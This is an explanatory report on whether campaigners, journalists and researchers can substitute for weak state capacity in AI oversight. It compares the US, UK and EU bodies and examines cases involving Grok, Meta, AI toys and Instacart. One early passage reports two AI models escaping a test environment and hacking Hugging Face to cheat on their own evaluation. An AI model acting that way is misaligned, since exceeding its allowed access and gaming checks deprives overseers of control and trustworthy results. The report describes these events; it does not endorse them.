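# Can non-state watchdogs substitute for weak state capacity in AI oversight?

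## What does a regulator do, and where do governments lack the means to do it?

AI oversight means finding out how artificial intelligence systems affect the people who use them or live with their decisions, and making the systems' operators correct what has gone wrong. In aviation, food and medicine, state regulators do most of the equivalent work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, points out that governments have largely not built comparable systems for AI. So campaigners, journalists, academics, non-profit testing organisations and security researchers do much of the checking, without any official standing. Whether they can stand in for the state depends on what a regulator does, and on which parts of that job governments are unable or unwilling to do.

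### State capacity and political will

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its policies. It consists of legal powers, money, skilled staff and information. It is separate from political will, the readiness to act, and a government can have either without the other. For example, a ministry that wants to act but employs no engineers can make good use of a university's test results, but if the ministry doesn't want to act, it will ignore them, and the university will have to turn to the press, the courts or the company itself.

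An incident in July 2026 exposed two gaps in the European Union's capacity that more determination would not have closed at the time. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes it as the first documented case of its kind. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Act also generally exempts tests that a company runs before it releases a model, so the case fell into a gray area for enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, which summarizes New York Times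 reporting.

The United States has more AI engineers than any other country and could pay for a large inspectorate. But in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor the pact, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

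In many cases it is harder to tell whether a government lacks the capacity or the will to regulate. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, meaning systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices. The duties now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The stated reason was a lack of capacity, as the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready. The New York Times reporting that Uuk summarises attributes the delay more to fears about competitiveness, which is a matter of will. Both explanations are probably true.

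Weak capacity can also make governments less willing to regulate. *Civil Society* (Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro, 2025), an essay written after the Paris AI summit, argues that public bodies struggle to attract talent because they cannot match the industry's money. They then depend on consultants or AI companies at every stage of policymaking. Officials who also face little growth and tight budgets find it hard to refuse a company that promises efficiency in return for light regulation.

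### The six regulatory tasks

A regulator has six tasks, and one aviation case illustrates them all. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight over Oregon.

1. Detecting harm means finding out that something has gone wrong or is about to. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, began work at once. A Portland schoolteacher found the missing panel in his back garden.
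2. Compelling information means obliging a company to hand over what it might prefer to keep. The Board had the legal power to demand Boeing's records and to question its staff.
3. Verifying claims means checking independently whether a company's statements are true. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, sent auditors into the factory to see whether workers were following the approved procedures.
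4. Setting binding standards means writing rules that a company must meet. No airliner carries passengers until the FAA has certified that its design satisfies published airworthiness rules.
5. Ordering corrections means making a company stop or repair something. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft until the airlines had inspected them.
6. Punishing or compensating means imposing a cost on the wrongdoer or making good the victim's loss. The FAA later proposed fines of about $3.1 million, and passengers sued.

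Detection is open to anyone with luck, skill or patience, and the schoolteacher needed no authority to find the panel. Verification takes skill and access to what is being checked, which its owner may refuse. The other four tasks depend on legal force, or on a company agreeing to act as if someone had that force over it. For example, a private group can publish a standard but cannot require a company to meet it.

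The tasks also depend on one another. The FAA could lift its grounding order only because it could check the repairs. ABC News makes a similar comparison with car safety, where one federal agency crash-tests cars, analyses the results, publishes the data and sets national standards. No American agency does all of that for AI models.

### Who the watchdogs are

A non-state watchdog is a campaign group, newsroom, academic team, non-profit evaluator or independent security researcher that examines AI systems without state authority. These watchdogs differ considerably in what they can see.

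Campaign groups test products or collect complaints from the people a system affects, then press companies and legislators for change. Newsrooms do similar investigative work, with the advantages of sources inside companies and an audience that companies care about. Academic teams run controlled experiments, often with only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs but nothing more. Non-profit evaluators specialise in testing the most capable models, usually by arrangement with the frontier developers that build them. Independent security researchers look for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Some do so through a bug bounty, a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report the kinds of flaws it lists.

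A company's own safety team is not a watchdog in this sense, since it answers to the company. A government testing institute is not one either, even if it has no power to give orders. It has public money and ministers listen to it, which changes how companies treat it.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The oldest argument for relying on outsiders comes from political science. Scholars had complained that the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz replied that these critics were looking for the wrong kind of supervision.

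McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished two kinds of congressional oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agencies' activities on its own initiative, through hearings, field visits and studies, hoping to catch and deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress examines little itself. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, object to them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. The name comes from the alarm boxes that cities once placed on street corners so that firefighters did not have to patrol for fires.

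McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators would rationally prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to inspecting agencies themselves ("police patrols"). Patrols waste time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, and because they only check a sample, they miss violations that matter to voters. Alarms draw attention to cases that somebody cares about, and the people who raise them do much of the work of looking. Because laws are often vague, specific complaints also help legislators work out what they meant.

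The argument applies readily to AI. No inspectorate could sample every use of every model, but users, employees and researchers are already present where models are used. The European Commission has set up channels for them to report problems, including a public complaints tool open to any person or organisation, a separate channel for businesses that build on somebody else's model, and a confidential line for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

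But an alarm works only if somebody notices the problem, and a job applicant whom software has rejected usually cannot see how it treated everyone else. The complaint also has to be credible. Arthur Lupia and McCubbins showed in 1994 that a legislator learns from an alarm only in certain circumstances, for instance when people who raise false ones stand to lose by it. Finally, somebody must have the power to act on the complaint. The Congress of the 1984 paper controlled the budgets and legal powers of the agencies that people complained about, and without that control the theory no longer predicts that alarms will work. New York City has enforced its law on hiring software largely by waiting for complaints, which makes it an early test of this argument. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore offer a case for dividing the work between outsiders and the state, but not for doing without the state.

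### The public bodies in late 2026

How much of a fire brigade exists for AI? Three public bodies come closest, and they are weak in different places.

The American centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would establish the centre in law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte,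 called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

The centre has lacked stable leadership as well as money. Its director lost the post in April within days of being hired. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular systems. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political pressure could mute the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring it more money.

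The centre still makes some of its work public. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much better a person can do a task, such as making a weapon, with an AI system than without it. The draft is useful to others who run such tests, but it does not show the public how any particular model performed.

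Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the UK's technology department, reports funding of £66 million a financial year, roughly eight times the American figure, and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

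All of this depends on companies' goodwill, because the institute has no regulatory power and a company may decline to cooperate. The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". These statements are hard to reconcile, though partial and informal access would fit both. Ministers have begun to consider using a cyber security bill to introduce legal duties, including the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, but the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says only that the government is exploring them. The institute also competes for staff with the firms it examines. Apart from senior leaders, its employees earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to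 join.

The EU's AI Office has the opposite problem. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has had most of the powers that the American and British bodies lack. The table compares the three bodies on the six tasks and lists the relevant articles of the AI Act.

| Task | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
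|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harm | Tests models that companies share | Takes complaints and whistleblower reports; can test models | Tests models that companies share |
| Compelling information | No | Yes (Article 91) | No |
| Verifying claims | By agreement with the company | Yes, with access to the model where needed (Article 92) | By agreement with the company |
| Setting binding standards | No; issues voluntary guidance | In part: the Act sets the duties and a code of practice adds detail | No |
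| Ordering corrections | No | Yes (Article 93) | No, though companies try to fix what it reports |
| Punishing or compensating | No | Fines (Article 101), but no compensation | No |

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the EU AI Office lacks staff. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament in June that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. A month later, Stan put the unit's staff at 36. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had earlier reported that the office's staff had well over 100 separate responsibilities.

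On 24 August, only three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But a unit of 40 cannot routinely inspect a whole industry, and *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) expects enforcement to follow complaints instead. If that is right, the Commission will run a fire-alarm system whether it planned to or not, and outside watchdogs will decide much of what it looks at.

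The shortage is worse among the national authorities of the 27 member states than at the Commission, though they are to enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. Each state had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as its single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026. These are wealthy jurisdictions. The Star's list of other countries with testing institutes includes Australia and Singapore but no African country.

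### What the American states require

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, and the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. But California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if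 lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. The state attorney general enforces the duties on large developers and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same plan but gives developers less time to report a safety incident, 72 hours. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to report or make false statements, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois has added a third, similar law, so a developer that sells across the country now answers to more than one state.

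Of the six tasks, these laws are strongest on compelling information, but only for the items they list. California can punish a developer for breaking its published framework, but the developer wrote the framework. Under SB 53, companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to submit to a third-party audit, which is a structured examination by a body that neither built nor runs the system. Reading the documents and checking whether they are true therefore falls largely to whoever has the time. AEI defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, which is reasonable provided somebody reads the disclosures.

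Even this may not last, because Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a federal framework that would override many state AI laws. It would also write the American testing centre into law and add provisions on frontier safety.

### Four positions

People who have thought about this disagree over what watchdogs are for, and their views fall into roughly four camps.

The most ambitious view is that watchdogs can substitute for the state. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* comes closest to this view. The 2026 essay, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Meta's platforms, calls for a "third way" independent of both companies and governments, made up of oversight boards, civil-society groups, academic laboratories and councils of users. Its main argument is that states cannot be trusted,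 rather than that they lack capacity. It cites Gabon's suspension of Facebook and TikTok and the US Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. The essay offers the Oversight Board as proof that the idea can work, because the Board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta. It acknowledges that the Board's wider recommendations are not binding, that Meta chose many of the first members, and that Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board. Another limit is that the rulings bind Meta only because it agreed to be bound, so a similar board could not bind a company that had not agreed.

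Others regard watchdogs as a stopgap, doing valuable work until governments catch up and then handing most of it over. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, said, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," adding that this was "the job of democratic institutions". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues more specifically that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Some outsiders seem to agree that the state should take on more of the work. AI Founders reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030.

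Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro hold that watchdogs work only alongside a capable state, and that the partnership should be permanent. Unlike supporters of the stopgap view, they would still want watchdogs once the state is strong. They describe civil society as a "counterpower" that keeps both companies and governments honest, and they want it to form alliances with regulators. They say these groups need shared methods, so that their findings are comparable, and stable funding, so that they stay independent.

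The last camp fears that relying on watchdogs delays building a proper regulator. If a charity finds the worst failures for free, a finance minister has less reason to pay for inspectors, and a company can point to its outside testers when legislators question it. The best evidence for this worry comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz used survey experiments to show that companies' voluntary programmes could reduce support for government regulation. Those companies were regulating themselves, though, and an investigator who embarrasses a company may well create demand for a law instead.

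All four camps accept that outsiders can detect harm. They disagree about the other five tasks, and above all about whether publicity, contracts and company promises can substitute for legal force.

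## What have campaigners and journalists found in consumer AI products?

Consumer products are the easiest AI systems for outsiders to examine, because anyone can buy a talking toy, open a chatbot or fill an online shopping basket. Four cases from August 2025 onwards are documented well enough to follow from the first test to the official response. They concern sexualised images that the chatbot Grok made on X, Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, toys with AI voices, and price tests on the grocery app Instacart.

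### Grok's images on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, which xAI owned at the time. A user could reply to someone else's photo, mention that account and ask for an altered version, which Grok then posted publicly. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos, and requests multiplied after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

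On 2 January, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had made since 25 December, without filtering for content. It then used Google's Gemini model to label the apparent age, gender and dress of anyone in each image, as Bouchaud (2026) reports in *Grok Unleashed*. Gemini classed 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those as showing women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. Gemini judged that 2% of the images showed someone aged 18 or younger, a group that includes some legal adults. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

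AI Forensics published these results on 5 January, three days after collecting the data. It warned that the collection was not exhaustive and that its conclusions applied only to the data it had. The group's later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), wrongly described all 50,000 posts as requests for images, although the original analysis had put the share of such requests at a quarter or more. The mistake doesn't affect the findings about the images, but a company could use it to discredit the rest of the research.

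### From 20,000 images to three million

On 22 January the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over earlier research on X, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Most news reports used this estimate.

CCDH started with a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted from 29 December to 8 January. It used an AI model to sort them and then scaled up the results. A table that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces gives the counts. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children. CCDH put the total number of Grok images in the period at about 4.62 million, so the calculation runs as follows:

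- All sexualised images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million
- Sexualised images of children: 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Each image in the sample therefore represents about 231 images on X. If the sample was random, the larger estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is much less precise relative to its size because it depends on 101 images, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

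A bigger sample would not fix other possible errors, such as misclassification. CCDH classified the images with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber. That score combines the share of flagged images that deserved the label with the share of deserving images that the model caught. It is good enough for a category that covers two thirds of the sample, where false alarms and misses partly cancel out, but not for one that covers one image in 200. If the model had wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the other images as sexualised pictures of children, it would have added about 100 false cases and doubled the count. CCDH therefore checked by hand every image flagged as showing a child. This removes false alarms but can't recover children whom the model missed, so misclassification is more likely to have made the estimate too low than too high.

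The definition of a sexualized image matters more, because CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or with sexual fluids, but also of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't look at the users' prompts. CCDH therefore could not tell whether an image showed a real woman digitally undressed by a stranger, an invented person, or a user who had altered their own photo. So three million is an estimate of how many revealing images Grok posted, and the number of victims or of illegal images could be much smaller.

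Finally, both estimates depend on the total of 4.62 million, so a 10% error in that figure would make each estimate wrong by 10%. The New York Times took its own total from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. Engadget says such services tend to have reliable data because they use X's official data feed.

Responding to doubts about CCDH's method, a spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was representative and that staff had reviewed it manually (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). A better defence is that other teams got similar results. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of women. AI Forensics' figures imply that 43% of its sample showed women in minimal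 attire. These numbers are close even though the teams used different models, samples and definitions.

The number of children is less certain. AI Forensics found 30 such images among 20,000, less than a third of the 101 that CCDH found, though most of the AI Forensics sample predates the surge.

### How X and the regulators responded

X and xAI did not answer the New York Times' request for comment, but X said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. On 8 January it limited Grok's image-making on X to paying users (some outlets give the date as 9 January), and on 14 January it stopped the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing. CCDH's estimate appeared eight days after the second change, so it can't have caused either one. AI Forensics' report might have contributed to the changes, as might complaints from the women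 in the pictures and letters from governments.

AI Forensics then checked whether the restrictions worked. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit images than the account on X had. X had also been slow to remove existing images. Of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still accessible on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*.

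The authorities moved quickly at first. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, the day AI Forensics published, and gave it four days to explain itself. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The European Commission opened a case on 26 January, and Britain's privacy regulator opened another on 3 February.

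Regulators have made slow progress since then. Ofcom's official case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), contained no finding against X when it was last updated on 14 October, 275 days after the case opened. Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to illegal content and promised more news before the end of the year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the European case was also undecided on 3 December, after 311 days. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok.

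But the British investigation also shows that a regulator can use legal powers to find problems beyond those already reported. In the week after it opened the case, Ofcom began sending X information requests that the company must answer accurately or face a fine. From the evidence it gathered, Ofcom learned of a fault largely unrelated to the reports that had prompted the case. Accounts whose owners had not proved their age could sometimes reach pornography that X was supposed to block. X fixed this at once.

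The law also has gaps. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images a chatbot makes in a private conversation without searching the web or sharing them with other users. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate app, where AI Forensics had found the worst material.

Reporters have kept finding failures in Grok. NBC found sexualised fakes of well-known women linked to Grok in April, and WIRED later did too. The material WIRED found disappeared soon after its reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. In a Reuters test, Grok made sexualised images even when the user said the person shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). An EU ban on AI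 tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Testers can show what a chatbot does, but the company can dismiss the output as a glitch. A leaked rulebook is better evidence of what the company intended. On 14 August 2025, Reuters published Jeff Horwitz's investigation *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, which drew on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, told staff and contractors which chatbot answers to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products.

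The rules in the document allowed Meta's chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and describe a child's attractiveness. They also allowed the chatbots to generate false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to a Reuters story carried by Global News.

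A leaked document can be a forgery or an abandoned draft, so the reporter has to authenticate it. Reuters asked Meta about the document in early August. Within two weeks, and before the story ran, Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. Meta told Reuters the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids* notes that Meta did not comment on the passage about race.

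Meta's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved the rules. Senator Edward Markey made this point in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, calling it "inexplicable" that the passage had ever been included. However, the rules can't show how often Meta's chatbots talked to children in this way, or whether they did at all. Finding out would require conversation logs, which Meta holds, or many test conversations.

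In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) argues that such rulebooks are among the best available guides to how an AI system will behave, and that companies should be more open about them. While they are secret, the public sees one only when an insider takes the risk of leaking it, which nobody can plan for.

The official response began the next day, when Senator Josh Hawley announced an inquiry and demanded the document's earlier drafts. On 11 September, 28 days after the story, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test and limit chatbots that act as companions to children. The FTC can force companies to answer, so it could ask the whole industry for the kind of information Reuters had obtained from one firm through a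 leak. But these orders are for a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law, and neither the study nor a Senate inquiry can fine Meta.

It also isn't clear which law would apply. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that a platform that lets users post troubling content differs from one that produces it. American law largely shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, but a company's liability for its own chatbot's output is unsettled.

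### Adults posing as children: AI toys

In November 2025 the campaign group US PIRG (the Public Interest Research Group) devoted much of its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), to AI. Testers talked to four toys marketed for children between 3 and 12: a stuffed rocket called Grok (from Curio, with no connection to Musk's chatbot), a robot called Miko 3, a small plastic robot called Robot MINI, and a teddy bear called Kumma. Kumma came from FoloToy, a company based in Singapore, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

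Of the toys tested, Kumma did worst. Combs (2025) reported that, in conversations lasting more than ten minutes, it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in depth. Among the less dramatic problems, some toys acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

FoloToy did not dispute the findings, and it suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit of them. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access for breaking its usage policies. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* dates this to the day after PIRG's report, but OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), published a week after the report, says "earlier this week". Kumma was back on sale by December. PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer explained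 how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, welcomed the companies' response but called it "far from a systemic fix" because AI toys remained almost unregulated (*OpenAI Blocks Toymaker*).

Cross was right about that. Almost a year later, the campaign group Alliance 4 Children found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Mortimer (2026) reported the findings in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, published by Byline Times on 6 November 2026. The group focused on a plush bunny marketed for toddlers that could imitate a parent's voice. When an adult spoke to it as a young child would, the bunny gave sexual answers and suggested that the child could consent to sexual touching. Amazon began removing the toy after the newspaper's enquiries, and eBay and the government were investigating.

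Three weeks later, 52 MPs and members of the House of Lords called for AI chatbot toys to be taken off sale until they were proven safe, according to Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*.

Both groups used adults who imitated children, mainly for ethical reasons, since nobody should use a real child to test whether a toy says something sexual. But an adult tester knows which subjects might break the toy's safeguards and can keep pushing, so the test may produce conversations that few children would have. In another British test, a toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. This shows that the toy would say such a thing when asked, but not that it would say it unprompted.

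A fair reply to this objection is that children repeat things they have overheard and play with a favourite toy for far longer than ten minutes, and that a toy for three-year-olds ought to refuse these subjects however they come up. Regulators already test ordinary toys by pulling and dropping them harder than most children would. The method is therefore good for finding failures that should never occur, but not for estimating how often they do. Campaigners found no sign of safety tests for 28 toys, but some manufacturers may have done tests without publishing them, so the figure doesn't show that all 28 are dangerous.

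### Instacart's price tests

Individual shoppers can't tell whether other people are seeing different prices. TechSpot's *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries* describes a test by the non-profits Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union. They recruited 437 volunteers in four American cities to fill identical Instacart baskets from the same shop at the same time and record the prices. This design rules out the two innocent explanations for any differences, that prices had changed during the day or varied between branches.

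The groups published their results on 9 December 2025. Nearly 75% of the items appeared at more than one price, with gaps of up to 23%, according to Tom's Guide's *Massive report discovers Instacart charges different prices at the same stores*. Some products had five different prices, and every volunteer had unknowingly been part of an experiment. The prices came from Eversight, an AI pricing tool that Instacart offered to retailers. The investigators also had an email, which Instacart had sent by mistake, that called one of the company's pricing tactics "smart rounding", according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart's AI-Enabled Pricing Experiments May Be Inflating Your Grocery Bill*.

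The groups' most quotable figure, that the practice could cost a family as much as $1,200 a year, is also their weakest. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the higher prices, and a test that shows some shoppers a higher price shows others a lower one. The study also shows that prices differed, but nobody can tell from the baskets alone whether the software assigned them at random or used information about the shopper.

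Instacart did not deny running the tests, but said they helped retailers to keep prices affordable, according to KSL's *Instacart's AI technology is hiking prices as much as 20%*. Consumer Reports started a petition asking the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, also wrote to the FTC. The FTC opened an investigation the following week, and Instacart ended the tests on 22 December, 13 days after the report. This timeline comes from Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025), which gives much of the credit to the groups' own report. The report probably deserves that credit, although the FTC's investigation would have been a good reason to stop anyway.

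Instacart promised that two families buying the same items from the same shop at the same time will now see the same prices, according to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*. The promise is specific enough for outsiders to check, but each check would require another few hundred people to shop at the same time.

### Who could make the companies act?

In all four cases, a company changed something within about two weeks of hearing from the investigators or reading their results, long before any authority reached a decision. This was easiest where another business had power over the product. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access to its model, and Amazon could remove the bunny from its site.

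Apple and Google had similar power over Grok, because they distribute its app and their rules prohibit apps that make such images. They had already removed similar apps from other developers. But Engadget reported that in January 2026 they left Grok in their stores even after 28 women's groups and other campaigners published an open letter. Private pressure of this kind may be weakest against the firms that matter most, because a small toymaker is easier to drop than one of Elon Musk's companies.

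The table sets the four cases against the six regulatory tasks.

| Task | Grok on X | Meta's chatbot rules | AI toys | Instacart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harm | Users complained; non-profits and a newspaper measured the scale | A reporter, through a leak | Campaigners posing as children | Non-profits with 437 volunteers |
| Compelling information | The British regulator, by legal demand | The FTC, by order | Nobody in the American case; British inquiry opened in 2026 | Within the FTC's powers once it opened an investigation |
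| Verifying claims | A non-profit retested Grok; reporters found later failures | Meta confirmed the document, but outsiders lacked its chat logs | Campaigners retested Kumma | Possible, but only with many shoppers at once |
| Setting binding standards | British and EU law, with a new EU ban from December 2026 | Meta wrote its own rules | OpenAI's usage policies bound FoloToy by contract | Instacart made a public promise |
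| Ordering corrections | Several countries banned Grok; X made its own changes | Meta made its own changes | OpenAI and Amazon acted against the sellers | Instacart made its own changes |
| Punishing or compensating | No decision in the British case by mid-October or the EU case by early December | Outside the powers of the Senate inquiry and the FTC study | Lost sales only | A fall in the share price |

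## Can outsiders oversee the algorithms that governments use?

Anyone can buy a talking toy and test it, but outsiders can't send test cases to the software a welfare office uses to pick claimants for fraud investigations. The office is also part of the state that would normally inspect the software. Giving the government more money and engineers doesn't solve the problem, because it may use them to score more people. Outsiders need help from a part of the state that doesn't answer to the agency, such as a court, a parliament or an independent supervisor, or from a law that requires officials to release documents.

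### How outsiders get evidence

Freedom of information laws let ordinary people compel public bodies, but not companies, to release documents. Officials can refuse only if an exception applies, typically for privacy, trade secrets or law enforcement. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries for the code, model files and training data behind welfare fraud software. This took two years and led to appeals in almost every country. Some countries, such as Ireland, increasingly charge requesters for the cost of answering.

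Requests can also uncover systems that were supposed to be gone. The Netherlands phased out a fraud scorecard nationally in 2020, but documents showed that several municipalities still used other software with the same scoring method, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. Reporters have used similar requests to investigate welfare software in Telangana, India.

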